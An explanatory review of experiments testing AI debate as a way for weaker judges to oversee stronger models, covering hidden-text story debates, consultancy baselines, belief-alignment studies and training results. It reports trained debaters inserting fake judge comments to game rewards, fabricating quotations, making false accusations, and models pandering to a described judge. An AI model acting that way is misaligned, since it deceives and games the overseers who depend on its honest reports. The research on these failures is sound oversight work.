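Many tests of debate in ordinary language use QuALITY, a collection of hard multiple-choice questions about long texts. In 2022, Alicia Parrish and colleagues held debates on these questions with human debaters and judges, first with one round of arguments and then with two. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) report in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* that neither version significantly improved the judges' accuracy.

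Michael, Mahdi and colleagues had more success in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023). Their questions were about science fiction stories, each around 28,000 characters long, which the debaters could read but the judge could not. Most participants were students from New York University's debate team. A debater could write 750 characters per turn, including up to 250 characters of quotations that the software verified as genuine. The judge could ask questions and decided when to end the debate, but lost a few points for every extra round. For comparison, judges questioned a single consultant, who had to defend the wrong answer half the time.

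In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Akbir Khan and colleagues replaced the student debaters with language models. The debates had three rounds, with at most 150 words per argument. For the main results, GPT-4-Turbo wrote 16 drafts of each argument and a second model picked the most persuasive one.

The table shows how often the judges chose the right answer.

| Year | Debaters | Judges | No help | Consultancy | Debate |
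|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | people | people | about 50% (chance) | 74% | 84% |
| 2023 | GPT-4 | people | about 50% (chance) | 80% | 78% |
| 2024 | GPT-4-Turbo | people | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| 2024 | GPT-4-Turbo | models | 48% | 54% | 76% |

Judges without help did little better than guessing, so most of the honest side's success came from what the debaters said and quoted. GPT-4 in 2023 was the exception to debate's lead over consultancy, partly because it was bad at defending wrong answers. Judges who questioned a GPT-4 consultant were right 87% of the time when it defended the wrong answer, but only 74% when it defended the right one. When human consultants defended the wrong answer, judges were right 60% of the time.

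### Quotations that debaters cannot fake

Hiding the story from the judge, like hiding the image in the digit experiment, gives the debaters knowledge that the judge lacks. Because the stories are fiction, the judge can't fall back on general knowledge. A verified quotation, like a revealed pixel, can mislead but can't be false. In Khan and colleagues' experiment, the software marked a quotation as verified only if it matched the text exactly, and the judge was told to trust only verified quotations.

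Quoting the story favors the honest debater. If the debaters couldn't quote, Alice and Bob could each invent a different plot, and the judge would be in the same position as with the hidden coin. With quotations, a liar has to argue for a wrong answer using sentences from a story in which it is wrong. Suppose the question is why a pilot abandoned the crew, and the right answer is that the captain ordered it. Alice says that the pilot panicked and quotes a line about trembling hands. Bob quotes the captain's order, and Alice can't find a line that contradicts it.

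The choice of questions helps Bob too. Both teams kept only questions that every annotator with unlimited reading time had answered correctly. There is therefore always something in the text that would convince a careful reader, and Bob only has to find it. (Michael and colleagues did drop questions that a sentence or two of context could settle.)

Quotations alone don't explain the result, though, because consultants also had them and used slightly more per round than debaters did. In 52% of the human consultancies that ended in a wrong verdict, the judge had failed to get the key evidence out of a dishonest consultant. In a debate, the opponent can quote that evidence. This is good evidence that refutation explains part of the result.

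Many of the mistakes in human debates also look fixable. In 46% of the mistakes, the honest debater did not use important evidence, and in 25% the judge stopped after a single round, before anyone could answer a lie. The 2018 rules require judges to rule against every exposed falsehood. The judges in these debates had no such instruction, but they usually did so when they caught an obvious falsehood.

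### Whether the advantage grows with skill

Khan and colleagues ran a tournament between 20 debaters, which they made from four language models by varying how each one chose or revised its arguments. They gave each debater two ratings using the Elo system from chess, one for defending right answers and one for defending wrong ones. The rating for right answers was generally higher, and the gap widened as debaters became more persuasive overall. Khan and colleagues take this to suggest that telling the truth is easier than lying in debates on these questions. Consultancy showed the opposite trend. When consultants chose from more drafts, their persuasiveness increased more for wrong answers than for right ones, and the judges became less accurate.

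This is about as direct a test of the central claim as anyone has run, and the result supports the claim. But the largest differences in persuasiveness were between the underlying models, and a stronger model is presumably also better at reading comprehension. Some of the growing advantage may come from finding the decisive sentence more often, which mainly helps the side that sentence supports.

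The 2023 experiment suggests the same thing. Replacing GPT-4 with skilled people raised judges' accuracy from 78% to 84% in debate and lowered it from 80% to 74% in consultancy, although the increase in debate wasn't statistically significant.

Those debaters were good at arguing, but nobody had trained them on the debate game itself. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), a project led by Samuel Arnesen, researchers trained debaters on the game using QuALITY stories hidden from the judge. They measured a debater's skill by its win rate against versions from other stages of training. In the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, Julian Michael reported that debate was the only method tested in which stronger debaters significantly improved the judge's accuracy. The team also trained a judge whose confidence matched its accuracy, because an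 AI judge in earlier work had believed the consultant about 90% of the time.

The trend is much weaker when nothing is hidden from the judge. Kenton and colleagues tested AI debaters and judges on nine sets of questions. Three sets used an article hidden from the judge. The rest covered subjects such as mathematics, logic and science, and the judge saw everything the debaters saw. Every debater had an advantage when defending the right answer. This advantage seemed to grow slightly with the debaters' skill when there was a hidden article, but there was no clear trend on the text questions without one.

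On those questions, debate also added little to what the judges could do alone. It helped GPT-3.5, made no significant difference to Gemini Pro 1.0, and made both the weakest judge and a judge as strong as the debaters less accurate. The honest side still won most debates, but mostly because the judge could have answered the question correctly without the debate. Even on questions with a hidden article, every judge did best when it could read the article.

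### Arguing against one's own belief

All these experiments treat a debater as a liar if it defends a wrong answer, but the debater may believe that answer. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, from October 2025, separates lying from being wrong by using questions without an agreed answer, such as whether a teacher should ignore cheating by a student who has had a hard time and needs to pass. The researchers asked four language models for their views on 300 questions, several times and in different words, and kept the 145 on which every model was consistent. The models then argued both sides of these questions, with a weaker model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, as the judge.

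All four had higher Elo ratings when they argued for what they believed. The researchers take this as support for the claim that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie. The result does suggest that sincerity helps, but agreement with the judge is a simpler explanation. The judge chose the same side of a question about 85% of the time, whoever argued for it, and the researchers attribute this largely to the judge's prior beliefs. Language models probably learn similar moral views, so a debater who argued for its own belief was often arguing for the judge's belief too. A judge known to disagree with the debaters would have made a better test.

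A second comparison had the opposite result. GPT-5 read pairs of arguments by the same model on the same question, one supporting the model's belief and one opposing it, without knowing which was which. It consistently rated the arguments against the model's belief as clearer and more relevant. Those arguments also cited more evidence and attacked the opponent more. The researchers suggest that lying takes more effort and so produces more elaborate arguments, as it can in people, but they are unsure whether this applies to AI. The two results needn't conflict, since different models did the judging and GPT-5 saw single arguments outside their debates. But a judge who prefers polished arguments might well favour the insincere side.

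The models could also choose which side to argue, knowing that their goal was to persuade the judge. When the researchers described a judge whose character clashed with a model's belief, such as a vindictive person, the model often switched to the side that judge would like. It rarely switched without a description. The judge in the actual debates was instructed to be objective, so the researchers did not test whether this pandering would have worked. Still, it is a bad sign for debate, which relies on debaters choosing the truth because it wins.

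### People who already have an opinion

People judging real controversies start with opinions, unlike people judging debates about an unfamiliar story. In the COVID-19 debates of *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, where GPT-4o argued both sides with references, the honest side won 70.1% of the time, up from 63.2% based on the judges' first impressions. Sceptics improved about as much as judges with mainstream views. The gap between debate and consultancy was smaller for sceptics only because consultancy helped them too.

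Much of debate's advantage came from keeping judges who were already right from changing their minds. Among judges with mainstream views who started with the correct answer, about 13% gave it up after a debate, compared with 36% after consultancy. When a consultant argued against a correct answer, roughly half of all judges abandoned it. False arguments were therefore persuasive, but much less so when an opponent argued against them.

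However, a gain of seven points is modest, and there may be no gain on other topics. In Liu and colleagues' 2026 debates about detective stories, the true side won only about half the time.

### Experiments without an assigned liar

Some experiments from 2026 come closer to the proposal by letting a model give its own answer. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) had one model solve a programming problem or an abstract grid puzzle. A critic then said whether it agreed, both argued their positions, and a weaker judge who could see the whole problem decided whether the solution was correct. In the comparison condition, the first model argued for its solution without a critic.

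Adding the critic helped in three of five pairings of models, by 7 to 16 points on a measure that gives correct and incorrect solutions equal weight. The judges accepted fewer wrong solutions without rejecting many more right ones. In the other two pairings, the critic was no better than the judge at telling right from wrong, and the judges did much less checking when there was a critic. A further round of rebuttals made no measurable difference. Because the critic was free to agree, the experiment tests whether a second model can expose mistakes, but provides little evidence about whether it can expose deliberate deception.

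The research group Arcadia Alignment imitated training by having a model write 50 solutions to each problem and 50 criticisms of each solution, then favouring those that did best with the judge. Without a critic, this made solutions to programming problems more convincing but less accurate. Adding a critic corrected this, but selecting for stronger criticisms brought no significant further gain. That result fits a little poorly with a theory in which honesty wins because both sides keep improving, although a test with 28 questions could easily miss a small effect.

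*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* reports on debaters that were actually trained to play the game, using mathematics problems. In one version, the researchers told Alice to give wrong answers. At first Alice complied, sometimes clumsily ("Wait, I was supposed to give a wrong answer"). But training rewarded Alice only for convincing the judge, and Alice learned to ignore the instruction and solve the problems correctly. This fits the 2018 proposal's prediction, but Alice also learned to do this without an opponent, so refutation can't be the whole reason. At the start of training, solving the problem was probably an easier way to convince the judge than defending a wrong answer.

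The opponent mattered more later in training. Without one, Alice learned tricks such as inserting fake comments from the judge. By 30% of the way through training, these appeared in about 90% of Alice's solutions. Alice didn't develop them when there was an opponent.

Bob's behaviour is less encouraging. Bob was told to confirm correct solutions but got more reward whenever the judge rejected one. Early in training Bob often conceded, but by the end hardly ever did. With a weakened judge, Bob routinely made up quotations or falsely accused Alice of misreading the problem, and the judge was easily swayed. A quotation checker like the one in the story debates would presumably have stopped the made-up quotations. False refutations can therefore succeed too, leading the judge to reject true answers.

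In a separate test, the researchers rewarded Bob for classifying solutions correctly, and Bob learned to do it well. When they instead rewarded Bob for getting the judge to reach the correct verdict, Bob improved slowly. Spotting a wrong answer was evidently much easier than convincing this judge that it was wrong.

### Why these tests are weaker than they look

Most of the experiments force somebody to defend a wrong answer, which makes consultancy look worse than it is. If the consultant has to lie half the time, a judge who always believes it will be right half the time. Recchia and colleagues also note that this kind of baseline can encourage judges to trust a machine too readily. When Kenton and colleagues looked only at cases where the consultant defended the answer it would have chosen itself, it was right on 88% of the questions with hidden articles, so a judge who always believed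 it would have scored 88%. On those questions, judges were more accurate after consultancy than after a debate in which one side defended its own choice. Debate did much better than consultancy in the cases where the model had chosen wrongly, which are the cases oversight is meant to catch.

When debaters are assigned sides, the debates also don't show what a debater would do if it could choose its side. As in the digit game, it might do best to lie on the minority of questions where lying wins.

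The dishonest debaters in these tests probably also argued well below their best. Michael and colleagues acknowledge that there may be strong dishonest strategies their debaters never found. Choosing the best of 16 drafts is also a weak way to search for such strategies, because it only finds arguments that the model would already write about once in 16 tries. Kenton and colleagues add that their models had already been trained to be honest, which may weaken the side that has to lie. If so, some of the honest side's advantage comes from that earlier training and could shrink as debaters learn to win.

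Finally, researchers can count honest wins only if they know the right answers, so they choose questions that people can already settle, and often ones on which careful readers all agree. The proposal is meant for questions that people can't already settle, where a true answer may have no decisive sentence to quote. The study of models' own beliefs did use questions without agreed answers, so it couldn't measure whether the judge was right.
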